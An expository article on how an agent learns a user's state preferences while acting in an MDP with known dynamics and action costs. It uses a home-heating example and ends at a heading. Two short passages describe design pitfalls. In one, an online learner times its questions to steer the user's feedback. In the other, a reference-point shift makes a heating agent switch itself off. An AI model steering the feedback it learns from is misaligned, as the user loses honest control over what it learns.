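# Learning a user's preferences over states while acting, with known dynamics and known action costs

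## The decision problem: known dynamics, known costs, unknown preferences

Preference elicitation is the process by which a program that makes decisions for someone, called an agent, learns what that person wants. Often the agent also does not know how its actions affect its surroundings. In one version of the problem, the agent knows how each action changes the world and what each action costs, but not how much the user values the resulting states. It has to learn this while acting for the user.

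Home heating is a common test case. An engineer can model the physics of a house and look up the price of electricity, but doesn't know how much a resident values a warmer bedroom at six in the morning. Shann and Seuken, in *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid*, proposed an algorithm that learns a resident's preferences and weighs comfort against heating cost as prices change. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) also separates preferences from costs, with a controller that computes discomfort from the occupants' feedback and energy cost from real-time prices.

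The formal problem goes back to Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009. They observed that the dynamics of a domain tend to stay stable while rewards vary from user to user, so someone has to elicit the rewards from each user separately. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, came to a similar design out of concern about very powerful AI. Dewey argued that the goals of an agent built to maximise a reward signal will often conflict with people's goals, and proposed instead a "value learner", which learns and maximises an initially unknown utility function. The designers must still tell such an agent what counts as evidence about that function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, connected preference elicitation to inverse reinforcement learning,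 which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour.

### The model and the heating example

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions using a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

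When the agent knows the costs and not the preferences, the reward splits in two:

reward = u(s′) − c(s, a)

Here u(s′) is the preference value of the state reached, c(s, a) is the known cost of the action that led there, and the net reward is u(s′) − c(s, a). Regan and Boutilier used a similar split in one of their test problems, in which a controller moves computing resources between servers. They treated the utility that each server gets from its resources as unknown and the cost of taking resources away as known. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into an unknown part that belongs to the human and a known part that belongs to the task. In its example, a reward for parallel parking is easy to write, but a self-driving car that maximises only this reward may park neatly and block in the cars next to it.

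The running example is a small heating problem. Each hour the agent sets the house to 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and the house reaches that temperature within the hour.

| Temperature | Comfort value u (dollars, unknown to the agent) | Heating cost c (dollars, known) | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The best choice is 20 degrees. The user prefers 22, but heating the house from 20 to 22 adds $0.40 of comfort and costs $0.50. The agent has to weigh both, because it would overheat the house if it considered only comfort and leave it at 18 if it considered only cost. This comparison is possible because both columns are in dollars, and it is much harder when the learned values have no unit.

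The value u(s) covers only one step in state s. Regan and Boutilier warn that people easily confuse this immediate reward with long-term value, because a state can look good just for the states it leads to. For example, a user who is asked how much a warm house is worth at four in the afternoon may include the value of a warm evening. An agent that used this answer as u(s) would count the evening twice, since its planning already accounts for later states.

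Realistic versions are far larger. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier (2019) built a simulated heating problem from household data in Austin, Texas. It has 3.5 million states, which record the date, the time, and the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The agent has ten heating and cooling actions, whose costs follow the local electricity price. There are too many state values to learn one at a time, so they use a statistical model in which similar states tend to have similar values. A common alternative, which *CRED* (2026) adopts, is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so the agent only has to learn the weights.

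### Occupancy vectors

With this split, the value of any policy takes a simple form. Suppose the agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀ and reaches s₁, then takes a₁ and reaches s₂, and so on. The policy's normalised value is

V = (1 − γ) · E[ (u(s₁) − c(s₀, a₀)) + γ(u(s₂) − c(s₁, a₁)) + γ²(u(s₃) − c(s₂, a₂)) + … ]

where E is the expectation over everything that chance might do. The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a discounted average per step.

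Now collect the preference terms state by state. Each visit to state s contributes u(s), discounted according to when the visit happens. The total weight on u(s) is therefore

η(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ 1{s₁ = s} + γ·1{s₂ = s} + γ²·1{s₃ = s} + … ]

where 1{…} equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The list of these weights, one per state, is the policy's occupancy vector. Its entries add up to one, and each gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends in a state. Writing C for the discounted average of the action costs, gathered in the same way, we get

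V = u · η − C

The dot product multiplies each state's preference value by its occupancy and sums the results. Amin and colleagues use the same identity, with the known part of the reward attached to states. In their setup the reward arrives after the transition, so the starting state does not count. The definition above follows this convention.

The agent can compute both η and C without asking the user anything. If M is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and μ the row vector of starting probabilities, then η = (1 − γ) μM(I − γM)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The cost C comes from a similar formula.

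With γ = 0.9, a heating policy that alternates between 20 and 22 degrees, starting at 20, has an occupancy of 0 for 18 degrees, about 0.526 for 20 and about 0.474 for 22. The 20-degree hours weigh slightly more because they come first. The comfort term is 0.526 × 0.50 + 0.474 × 0.90, or about 0.69 dollars. Subtracting the average cost of about 0.54 leaves 0.15 dollars an hour, less than the 0.20 that staying at 20 degrees earns.

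### What known dynamics buy

Every policy now has a known vector η and a known number C, so the only unknown in its value is u. For any guess at u, finding the best policy is an ordinary planning problem that standard methods such as linear programming can solve. If the agent later revises its guess, it has to plan again, but it doesn't have to relearn how the house responds to the heating.

The agent can also plan with a range of possible valuations instead of a single guess. Perrault and Boutilier start from a probability distribution over the user's possible valuations, and note that a risk-neutral agent with no further chance to ask should plan with the expected values. This is because neither η nor C depends on u, so averaging V over the possible valuations gives the same result as computing V with the average u. If the agent thinks the comfort of 22 degrees is equally likely to be worth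 0.70 or 1.10 dollars, it should heat as if the figure were 0.90. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a set of valuations that fit what the user has said so far, and choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall over that set is smallest. Their rule guards against the worst case and needs no prior distribution, but it takes more computation.

Some uncertainty about u also has no effect on which policy is best. Since the entries of η add up to one, adding the same amount to every preference value raises every policy's value by that amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The zero for 18 degrees in the table is therefore only a reference point. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions yield the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. So the agent only has to learn the differences between states' preference values, and for a particular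 task rough estimates of those differences may be enough. In the heating example, it is enough to know that going from 18 to 20 degrees is worth more than 0.30 dollars and going from 20 to 22 is worth less than 0.50.

Regan and Boutilier measured how much of the reward function can stay unknown when an agent finds an optimal policy. They generated 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each and let the agent ask yes-or-no questions about whether a given reward exceeded a given bound. Its best strategy for choosing questions used the visitation frequencies of the policies under consideration (occupancies that also record the action) to find the rewards that mattered. On average, it reached a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, when about 68% of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the reward intervals, remained. The simulated users answered without error,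 unlike real ones. Still, the agent needs fewer questions because it can work out from the dynamics that many states hardly affect the choice of policy.

Planning questions and actions together is much harder than planning actions for a given u. Perrault and Boutilier show that the combined problem is a partially observable MDP, where part of the state is hidden from the agent. The hidden part is the user's valuation, which never changes. Even simple problems of this type are often impractical to solve exactly, so practical systems use approximations.

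Known dynamics and costs are also an idealisation. For the later system in *Adaptive Home Heating under Weather and Price Uncertainty using GPs and MDPs*, Shann and Seuken had to predict future weather and electricity prices. The model allows for random weather as long as the agent has the right probabilities for it. If the probabilities are wrong, the agent computes the wrong occupancies, and learning more about the user won't correct them.

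### The user, not the agent, experiences the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. A program learning a video game receives its score after each move and can learn what a state is worth by visiting it. Regan and Boutilier call observable reward a "convenient fiction" outside settings with simple, objective measures of performance. Comfort is a good example, because the user feels it and the agent cannot measure it.

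Suppose the heating agent guesses that 22 degrees is worth 1.10 dollars an hour to the user, when it is really worth 0.90. It computes a net reward of 0.30, heats to 22, and loses the user 0.10 an hour compared with 20 degrees, or 72 dollars over a thirty-day month. Nothing it can measure contradicts the guess, since the thermometer shows 22 and the bill comes to 0.80 an hour, both as predicted. The agent won't discover the mistake by heating for longer unless the user says or does something that reveals it.

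Perrault and Boutilier construct an extreme case in which the user values exactly one of roughly n states, at x per step. The agent can move freely among these states but cannot tell which one the user values. A single free question would reveal it, but the agent can ask only from a special state that costs y to enter. With n = 10,000, x = 100, y = 10 and γ = 0.9, their formulas give a total discounted value of 0.1 for an agent that never asks and about 801 for one that enters the special state and asks.

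Ordinary reinforcement learning with known dynamics is a special case of Perrault and Boutilier's model in which the agent gets one free question after each step, about the state and action it has just left, and every other question has infinite cost. Regan and Boutilier's agent, by contrast, may ask about any state at any time. It never has to visit a state to learn about it, so it doesn't face the usual trade-off between trying something new and repeating what has worked. Perrault and Boutilier doubt that users can answer so freely. In their model, answers about conditions the user has not felt recently are noisier and take more effort, so the agent faces the trade-off again. For example, it may have to let the house get warmer before it can usefully ask about warmth.

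The other source of information is the user's behaviour, which is also incomplete. Perrault and Boutilier point out that if electricity becomes cheap at night while the user sleeps, her past behaviour does not show how she would have used the low price. In assistance games, a related family of models, the user and the assistant work towards a shared reward that the assistant does not know at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents these games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated version in which the assistant observes only the human's actions.

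### Learning first or learning while acting

Many systems learn the reward in one stage and optimise it in another. The algorithm in *CRED*, for example, runs for a fixed number of rounds, asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and updating its beliefs about the reward weights. Regan and Boutilier also treat elicitation as separable from control. This makes sense when the user has time to answer questions before anything is at stake. A heating agent in an occupied house has no such period, because leaving the heating unchanged while it asks questions is also a decision that affects the user.

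In Perrault and Boutilier's 1,000-hour simulation, an agent that asked a question in each of the first 200 hours and then stopped earned 55.0 dollars of discounted reward after the cost of the questions, less than the 57.3 dollars earned by an agent that did nothing. An agent that asked only when it expected the answer to be worth more than the cost of asking earned 64.6 dollars. Without discounting, the early questioner earned nearly as much as the selective one (861 dollars against 892), so the case against asking everything first depends heavily on how much later rewards are discounted.

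Learning while acting carries a risk that a separate learning stage mostly avoids. When an agent maximises a reward function that it is still learning, the human's feedback becomes one of the things it optimises (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*). A badly designed heating agent, for example, might ask its questions on mild evenings, when the user is most likely to accept 18 degrees.

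## What to ask the user, and what each answer reveals

To run the heating well, the agent needs to know how much the user gains from going from 18 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 22. At least five kinds of feedback can help it learn this. The table uses the running example, where heating costs $0.30 an hour at 20 degrees and $0.80 an hour at 22.

| Feedback | In the heating example | Link to u | What it leaves open |
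|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a state | "What is an hour at 22 degrees worth to you?" | answer = u(22) + error | Only the error, if the user answers in dollars; the spacing between states, if she answers in stars |
| Comparison of two states | "Would you rather have an hour at 22 or at 20?" | u(22) > u(20) | The size of the difference |
| Relative value query | "How much more is an hour at 22 worth to you than an hour at 20?" | answer = u(22) − u(20) + error | A constant added to every value |
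| Choice of action | "At today's price, should I heat to 20 or to 22?" | u(20) − 0.30 > u(22) − 0.80, if she picks 20 | Every u that satisfies the inequality |
| Correction | The user turns the thermostat down from 22 to 20 | The same inequality, if she has the price in mind | The same, and her reason for the change |

**Ratings.** A rating in dollars gives the agent u(s) directly, apart from the user's error. Perrault and Boutilier call this a value query and consider it hard to answer in home heating. Few people have put a price on an hour at 22 degrees. Star ratings are easier to give, but the agent can't tell how many cents separate three stars from four, so it learns only the order of the states. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that a ranking built from ratings contains more information than a single comparison,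 but that it is unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

**Comparisons.** A user who prefers 22 to 20 and 20 to 18 might value 18, 20 and 22 at 0, 0.50 and 0.90 dollars, or at 0, 0.10 and 5.00. The agent should heat to 20 in the first case and to 22 in the second. Comparing bundles of states narrows down the possible values. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* builds on a method by Weng and Zanuttini in which the agent asks questions of the form "is r₁ + r₃ at least as good as 2r₂?" Here, the agent could offer one hour at 18 and one at 22, or two hours at 20. A user with the values in the running example takes the two hours at 20, worth 1.00 against 0.90, so the agent learns that u(18) + u(22) ≤ 2u(20). Each answer adds a linear constraint on u, and the agent asks again only when its existing constraints don't settle a comparison. More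 bundles would determine the ratio between the values of the two temperature steps, but not those values in dollars, which the agent needs when it subtracts a cost.

In a **relative value query**, the user states in dollars how much more they value one state than another. In Perrault and Boutilier's example, the user says how much they would need to save on electricity to accept a one-degree change for one hour. The answers determine the user's values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The user doesn't have to consider heating costs or predict the weather.

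The agent can ask the user to **choose between actions**. Suppose she picks 20 degrees over both 18 and 22 at today's price. The agent learns that going from 18 to 20 is worth the cost to her and going from 20 to 22 is not, which is all it needs to know today. If the cost of 22 degrees then falls to $0.65, the step from 20 to 22 costs $0.35 instead of $0.50, and the agent can't tell from her earlier answer whether that step is now worth it. Perrault and Boutilier object that this kind of question makes the user weigh costs against benefits, which she wanted the agent to do for her.

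**Demonstrations and corrections.** Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a demonstrated course of action as better than every alternative. In terms of occupancy vectors, a demonstration D gives the agent one inequality for each other policy π:

u · η(D) − C(D) ≥ u · η(π) − C(π)

Wirth and colleagues point out that most such methods assume optimal demonstrations, and that the agent gets no feedback on courses of action the user didn't show. The user's motive also matters. A user who turns the heating down from 22 to 20 because of the bill may still find 22 more comfortable, as in the running example. If the agent attributes her correction to comfort alone, it wrongly concludes that u(20) > u(22).

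### How hard the questions are

Perrault and Boutilier rank simple comparisons as easier to answer than relative value queries. They also wrote down a model of how the difficulty of a relative value query depends on the two states, A and B. The standard deviation of the user's error is

σ = k₁ + k₂ · [ d(A, B) + minᵢ (1 + δ)^(t − i) · ( d(A, xᵢ) + d(B, xᵢ) ) ]

where d is the total difference between two states across all their features, xᵢ is the state the user was in at hour i, t is the current hour, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. The minimum picks out the past hour that helps the user most, and the first distance makes her error grow when the two states differ in more ways. The effort of answering follows the same formula with one more term, k₃ / (1 + e^d(A, B)), which is largest when the two states are almost the same. This reflects the "just noticeable difference" of psychophysics,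 the smallest change that a person can detect.

The principles are plausible, but Perrault and Boutilier chose the constants themselves and tested the model on simulated users. A designer would have to measure the constants in real householders before relying on them.

### Turning comparisons into estimates

People don't answer comparisons perfectly, and their inconsistency is informative. The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

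P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β(u(A) − u(B)). When the two values are equal, the user picks each state half the time, and as the gap widens her choices become more predictable. The parameter β measures how consistent she is. The agent looks for the values of u that make the user's answers most probable, often starting from a prior distribution.

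Suppose β is 5 per dollar. A user for whom 22 degrees is worth $0.40 more than 20 will pick it about 88% of the time. If she picks 22 in 88 of 100 comparisons, the agent can divide the log odds, ln(88/12) ≈ 2, by 5 to recover a difference of about $0.40. If β were 10, the same answers would imply a difference of only $0.20. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the difference, so the agent can learn the scale of u only if it knows β from another source. If the user never makes a mistake, every frequency is 0 or 100%, and the agent learns only the order of her preferences.

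### What "I prefer A to B" means

A user can confuse immediate value with long-term prospects in comparisons as well as in ratings. Suppose the agent asks her to choose between two situations at four in the afternoon. In A, the house is at 22 degrees and the price of electricity is about to triple for three hours. In B, the house is at 20 degrees and the price stays the same. A is better for the current hour, at 0.90 against 0.50, but B is better over four hours. In A, heating will cost more than it is worth, so the best plan is to let the house drop to 18 degrees, which leaves the total at 0.90. In B, the user gets 0.50 now and a net 0.20 in each of the next three hours, for a total of 1.10.

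She then answers "I prefer B" because her prospects are better from there, even though she is more comfortable at 22 than at 20. An agent that reads her answer as u(20) > u(22) ranks the two temperatures backwards.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, a state preference often refers to long-run prospects. Wirth and colleagues define "state A is preferred to state B" to mean that some action in A is better than every action in B. These preferences give a policy directly, because the agent only has to move towards the most preferred state it can reach, but the user has to predict how things will go from each state. Wirth and colleagues note that short-term preferences leave it unclear whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one.

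Immediate values are more useful than long-run preferences to an agent that knows the dynamics and action costs. The agent can do the predicting itself, and an immediate value stays valid when the price of electricity changes, while a long-run preference depends on the old price. The agent can still learn from long-run answers if it knows they are long-run. For each candidate u, it computes the best achievable value starting from A and from B, then checks whether the comparison agrees with the user's answer. It is simpler to ask for immediate values by adding "for one hour" to the question, though users may think ahead anyway.

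There is evidence that people do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of how people choose between short segments of behaviour. In the standard model, people go by the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

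In their alternative, people go by regret, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

where V*(s) is the best total reward achievable from state s. One of their illustrations has a car speeding towards a brick wall, which it has not yet hit, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the second has lost anything so far. Most people would prefer the second, and so does the regret model, since it takes into account where each segment ends.

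To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to drive a delivery van around a grid, with gains and losses given in dollars, and then asked for their preferences between pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out answers. Random guessing scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Neither model predicts people closely, and the data come from a single map, but where a segment started and ended clearly influenced the answers.

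They also found that unlimited answers always identify the best policies if the answers follow regret, but may not if they follow partial return, especially if they are free of error. For example, a user might compare the outcomes of a gamble, which either wins some amount or loses 10 with equal chances, with a safe option worth 0. The user will rank the win above the safe option and the loss below it whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. Two further failures matter less for the heating agent. One arises in tasks that can end early, where adding a constant to the reward changes the best policy, and the other arises when the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

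### What the agent learns under the wrong model

Most systems assume that people answer by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually answer by regret, such a system learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. This is the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the value of behaving optimally from the start. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one.

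The exact advantage, used as a reward, leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward, which may explain why systems built on the wrong model often work. But in tasks that can end, errors in the learned approximation may make the agent seek or avoid the end for no good reason. In 75 of 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, treating the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues' hypothesis about this bias correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs.

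The mistake can be worse for an agent that adds known costs to learned preferences, because the advantage already includes the costs. In the running example, the net rewards of 0, 0.20 and 0.10 for 18, 20 and 22 degrees give advantages of −0.20, 0 and −0.10. An agent that mistakes these advantages for comfort values subtracts the heating costs a second time, gets −0.20, −0.30 and −0.90, and leaves the house at 18. It could avoid this by treating the advantages as complete net rewards, but they would be out of date as soon as the price changed. If the price halved, the best temperature would be 22, but the old advantages would still be highest at 20.

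### Turning stated differences into estimates

Relative value queries lead to simpler arithmetic. Perrault and Boutilier use a Gaussian process, in which the values of all the states have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function specifies how strongly any two values vary together.

Let K be the matrix of covariances between the states, and y the list of the user's answers. Let D be a matrix with one row per question, with 1 for the first state in the question, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. If the prior mean is zero and each answer has error variance σ², the updated estimates are

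mean = K Dᵀ (D K Dᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K − K Dᵀ (D K Dᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ D K

Suppose, before asking anything, the agent assigns the value of an hour at each temperature a standard deviation of $0.50. It sets the covariance between the values of two temperatures to 0.25 · exp(−(difference in degrees)² / 8), which is 0.152 for temperatures two degrees apart and 0.034 for those four degrees apart. It asks how much more an hour at 22 is worth than an hour at 20. The user says $0.40, and the error in that answer has a standard deviation of $0.10.

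The prior variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.152, or about 0.197. The agent multiplies the answer by 0.197 / (0.197 + 0.01) and gets an estimated difference of $0.38, slightly below the stated one because the user may have made a mistake. Its uncertainty about the difference falls from $0.44 to $0.10. Its uncertainty about the value of 22 degrees alone falls only from $0.50 to $0.45, because the answer contains almost no information about the overall level.

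Now the user says that 20 is worth $0.50 more than 18. Using both answers, the agent estimates that the two steps are worth $0.48 and $0.38, each with a standard deviation of $0.10. The first step is worth more than its cost of $0.30 and the second less than its cost of $0.50, so the agent should heat to 20. It is less certain about the second step, because that estimate is only a little more than one standard deviation below the cost.

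Perrault and Boutilier could calculate this update exactly because the difference between two normally distributed values is also normally distributed. Yes-or-no comparisons break this property, so they need approximate methods. The running time grows with the cube of the number of answers, which is tolerable when the aim is to ask few questions. Perrault and Boutilier also tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Their version didn't estimate the uncertainty in its predictions, so the agent couldn't use it to decide whether another question was worth asking.

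### Comparisons with large reward models

A Gaussian process suits problems with a few features, such as temperature and time of day. When the reward model is a neural network, tracking uncertainty takes much more computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) propose PreferenceEKF, which combines the Bradley-Terry model with an extended Kalman filter. The filter keeps a normally distributed estimate of hidden quantities and corrects it after each measurement, approximating curved relationships with straight lines. Here, the hidden quantities are the network's parameters and the measurements are the user's answers. To reduce computation, the filter adjusts the parameters along only 200 directions. It also learns from each answer once, while the methods it was compared with reused all the earlier answers.

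Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 comparisons on each of 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and mazes. Across all the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four alternatives. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble, which trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik checked whether PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies on only one task, where it did best on one measure and second best on another.

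These main experiments used answers simulated from the Bradley-Terry model with partial returns, so they show how efficiently the method learns when that model is right. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many people, no method predicted them well. PreferenceEKF maintains a single bell-shaped estimate, which suits one user better than a household whose members disagree about the temperature.

### How many answers the agent needs

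Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, studied how many comparisons it takes to find a "compatible" reward, meaning one that reproduces the user's preferences between every possible pair of trajectories. They consider tasks with H stages, S states and A actions, where the reward can be different at every stage. Their worst-case minimums depend on what the user provides:

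| Answers | Minimum number of questions | With 100 state-action pairs, per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free, agent fixes all questions in advance | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 4,950 |
| Error-free, agent adapts its questions | on the order of HSA log₂(SA) | roughly 660 |
| Exact probability of each preference | H(SA − 1) | 99 |

The first two figures come from sorting. An agent that must fix its questions in advance has to compare every pair, and one that can adapt needs at least as many comparisons as the best sorting methods. The third figure is much smaller because an exact Bradley-Terry probability gives the size of a difference as well as its direction. Drago and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since nobody can report such a probability. But a relative value query gives the same kind of information in dollars. If the answers had no errors, S − 1 of these queries would determine the values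 of S states up to a constant, so the three temperatures would take two queries.

Drago and colleagues prove that, when answers are error-free, leaving out even one necessary question can in the worst case make the error in the recovered reward as large as the whole range of possible rewards. But they want a reward that is accurate everywhere, so that it carries over to new situations. An agent that only needs a good policy, like the heating agent, can ignore many states, as in Regan and Boutilier's experiments.

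When the user makes Bradley-Terry errors, the agent has to repeat its questions to estimate the probability of each answer, and the most useful questions are those on which the user is nearly undecided. After n repetitions of a question whose true probability is p, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). With 100 repetitions, this is 0.2 when p is 0.5 and 1.0 when p is 0.99. A user who almost always gives the same answer therefore reveals little about how strongly she feels. Ideally, the agent ranks all the options and asks the user to compare each with the next.

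Perrault and Boutilier's model of effort implies the opposite, since it makes nearly identical states the most tiring to compare. Drago and colleagues call their result counterintuitive and suggest that it may reflect a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. A designer who follows their result literally may repeatedly ask a householder whether she prefers 20.5 or 21 degrees.

### Telling the user what to look at

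The agent can also get more from each answer by telling the user what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a robot that has learned from a person's demonstrations. People attend to only a few things at once, so the demonstrations teach the robot some features of the task well and others badly. Merker and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with an attention level βₗ for each feature l:

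P(A over B) = logistic( Σₗ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)) )

where wₗ is the feature's weight in the reward and φₗ(A) its total along trajectory A. If the user ignores a feature, its βₗ is zero. The robot discards what it had concluded about the badly taught features, which steers its questions towards them, and it can ask the user to concentrate on them. In simulation, resetting its beliefs in this way improved performance over standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

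They then tested both ideas on 12 people, each of whom tried all four combinations of old or reset beliefs with or without an explanation. The participants taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, answering ten comparisons on each of two tasks per combination. Resetting the beliefs and adding explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference. The study tests how well people can convey a goal they have been given, when the robot has already been told correctly which features it learned badly.

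Directing a user's attention to one feature has a drawback for an agent that has to make trade-offs. In the simulations with one badly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The answers were only about that feature, so the robot learned nothing more about how to balance it against the others. One participant likewise wasn't sure how much to prioritise the highlighted feature. A heating agent that asks a user to think only about humidity will learn which humidity she likes, but not how many degrees of warmth she would give up for it.

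Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering comparison questions with that of physically guiding a robot arm, using scores from a separate group of 12 people. On a standard workload questionnaire, comparisons scored far lower for physical demand (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance, and most of it disappeared without the physical demand scores. Turning a thermostat takes hardly any physical effort, so comparisons would lose most of this advantage over corrections in home heating.

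## Weighing learned preferences against known action costs

Preference values learned from comparisons often have no unit. This wouldn't matter if actions had no costs, because multiplying every u(s) by a positive number k multiplies every policy's value, u · η, by k, so the best policy stays the same. When actions have costs, a policy is worth k(u · η) − C. Only the first term scales with k, so changing k can change which policy is best.

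| k | Net reward at 18 | Net reward at 20 | Net reward at 22 | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 22 |

In the heating example, going from 18 to 20 degrees adds 0.50k dollars of comfort and $0.30 of cost, so it is worthwhile when k is above 0.6. Going from 20 to 22 adds 0.40k dollars of comfort and $0.50 of cost, so it is worthwhile when k is above 1.25. The best choice is 18 degrees for k below 0.6, 20 between 0.6 and 1.25, and 22 above 1.25.

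### How the best policy changes with the scale

The same pattern holds in any MDP. Plotted against k, each policy's value is a straight line that starts at −C and has slope u · η. Near k = 0 the cheapest policy is best. As k grows, policies with more preference value overtake it, and a policy that has fallen behind never catches up, because its line is less steep. For large k the most preferred policy wins, whatever it costs. Two policies π and π′ swap places at the breakpoint

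k = (C(π′) − C(π)) / (u · η(π′) − u · η(π))

which is the extra cost divided by the extra preference value. Some policies are never best. If heating to 20 cost $0.60 instead of $0.30, the agent should go straight from 18 to 22 once k passed 0.89.

How much does a wrong scale cost the user? Suppose the agent plans with ku when the true values are u, and picks π when the best policy is π*. Since π looked at least as good as π* at the wrong scale, a little algebra gives

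loss ≤ |1 − k| · |u · η(π*) − u · η(π)|

An agent with k = 0.5 leaves the house at 18 degrees. The bound on the loss is 0.5 × 0.50, or $0.25 an hour, and the actual loss is $0.20 an hour, or $144 over a thirty-day month. An error of 20% in either direction causes no loss here, because 20 degrees is still the best temperature under the mistaken estimate.

### Which preference functions are interchangeable

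Rescaling is one instance of a more general problem, since only preference functions that differ by a constant are interchangeable in every task. Amin and colleagues call such functions behaviourally equivalent, and the proof of their Proposition 1 shows how known costs reveal any other difference.

Suppose two functions u and u′ differ by more than a constant, and the cost of each state equals u′. If the user's values are u′, her net reward is zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. If her values are u, her net reward is u − u′, which is lower in some state i than in some state j. Suppose the agent is in state i and can either stay there or move to j for good. Staying is a mistake if the user's values are u, but not if they are u′.

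For example, let u′ be half of u. If heating cost $0, $0.25 and $0.45 an hour at the three temperatures, a user with the halved values would be indifferent between them. A user with the original values would prefer 22 degrees, which would give her a net benefit of $0.45 an hour.

Some other changes to a reward don't affect how policies rank, even with action costs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes that can't be detected from different kinds of data. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, with or without costs, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. When the reward depends only on the state reached, as u(s′) does,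 Φ must be constant, so shaping adds the same constant to every value. This agrees with Proposition 1.

The cancellation fails when the agent can end the episode early. A constant b added to every hour adds b / (1 − γ) to the total reward if the agent runs forever, and an amount closer to zero if it stops, so a positive constant favors continuing and a negative one favors stopping. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring Φ to be zero in terminal states, where the episode ends and the reward stays at zero.

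Suppose the heating agent can switch itself off for good, and its designer counts everything afterwards as zero. With γ = 0.9 and the original values, holding the house at 20 degrees is worth 0.20 / 0.1, or 2 dollars, so the agent keeps running. If the designer measures comfort relative to 20 degrees instead of 18, the values become −0.50, 0 and 0.40, and the net rewards become −0.50, −0.30 and −0.40. The best temperature is still 20, but all three net rewards are negative, so the agent switches itself off even though the user's preferences haven't changed. The designer can prevent this by treating "off" as another state with its own preference value, and having the agent ask the user how an hour without heating compares with an hour at 18.

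### Fixing the scale with money

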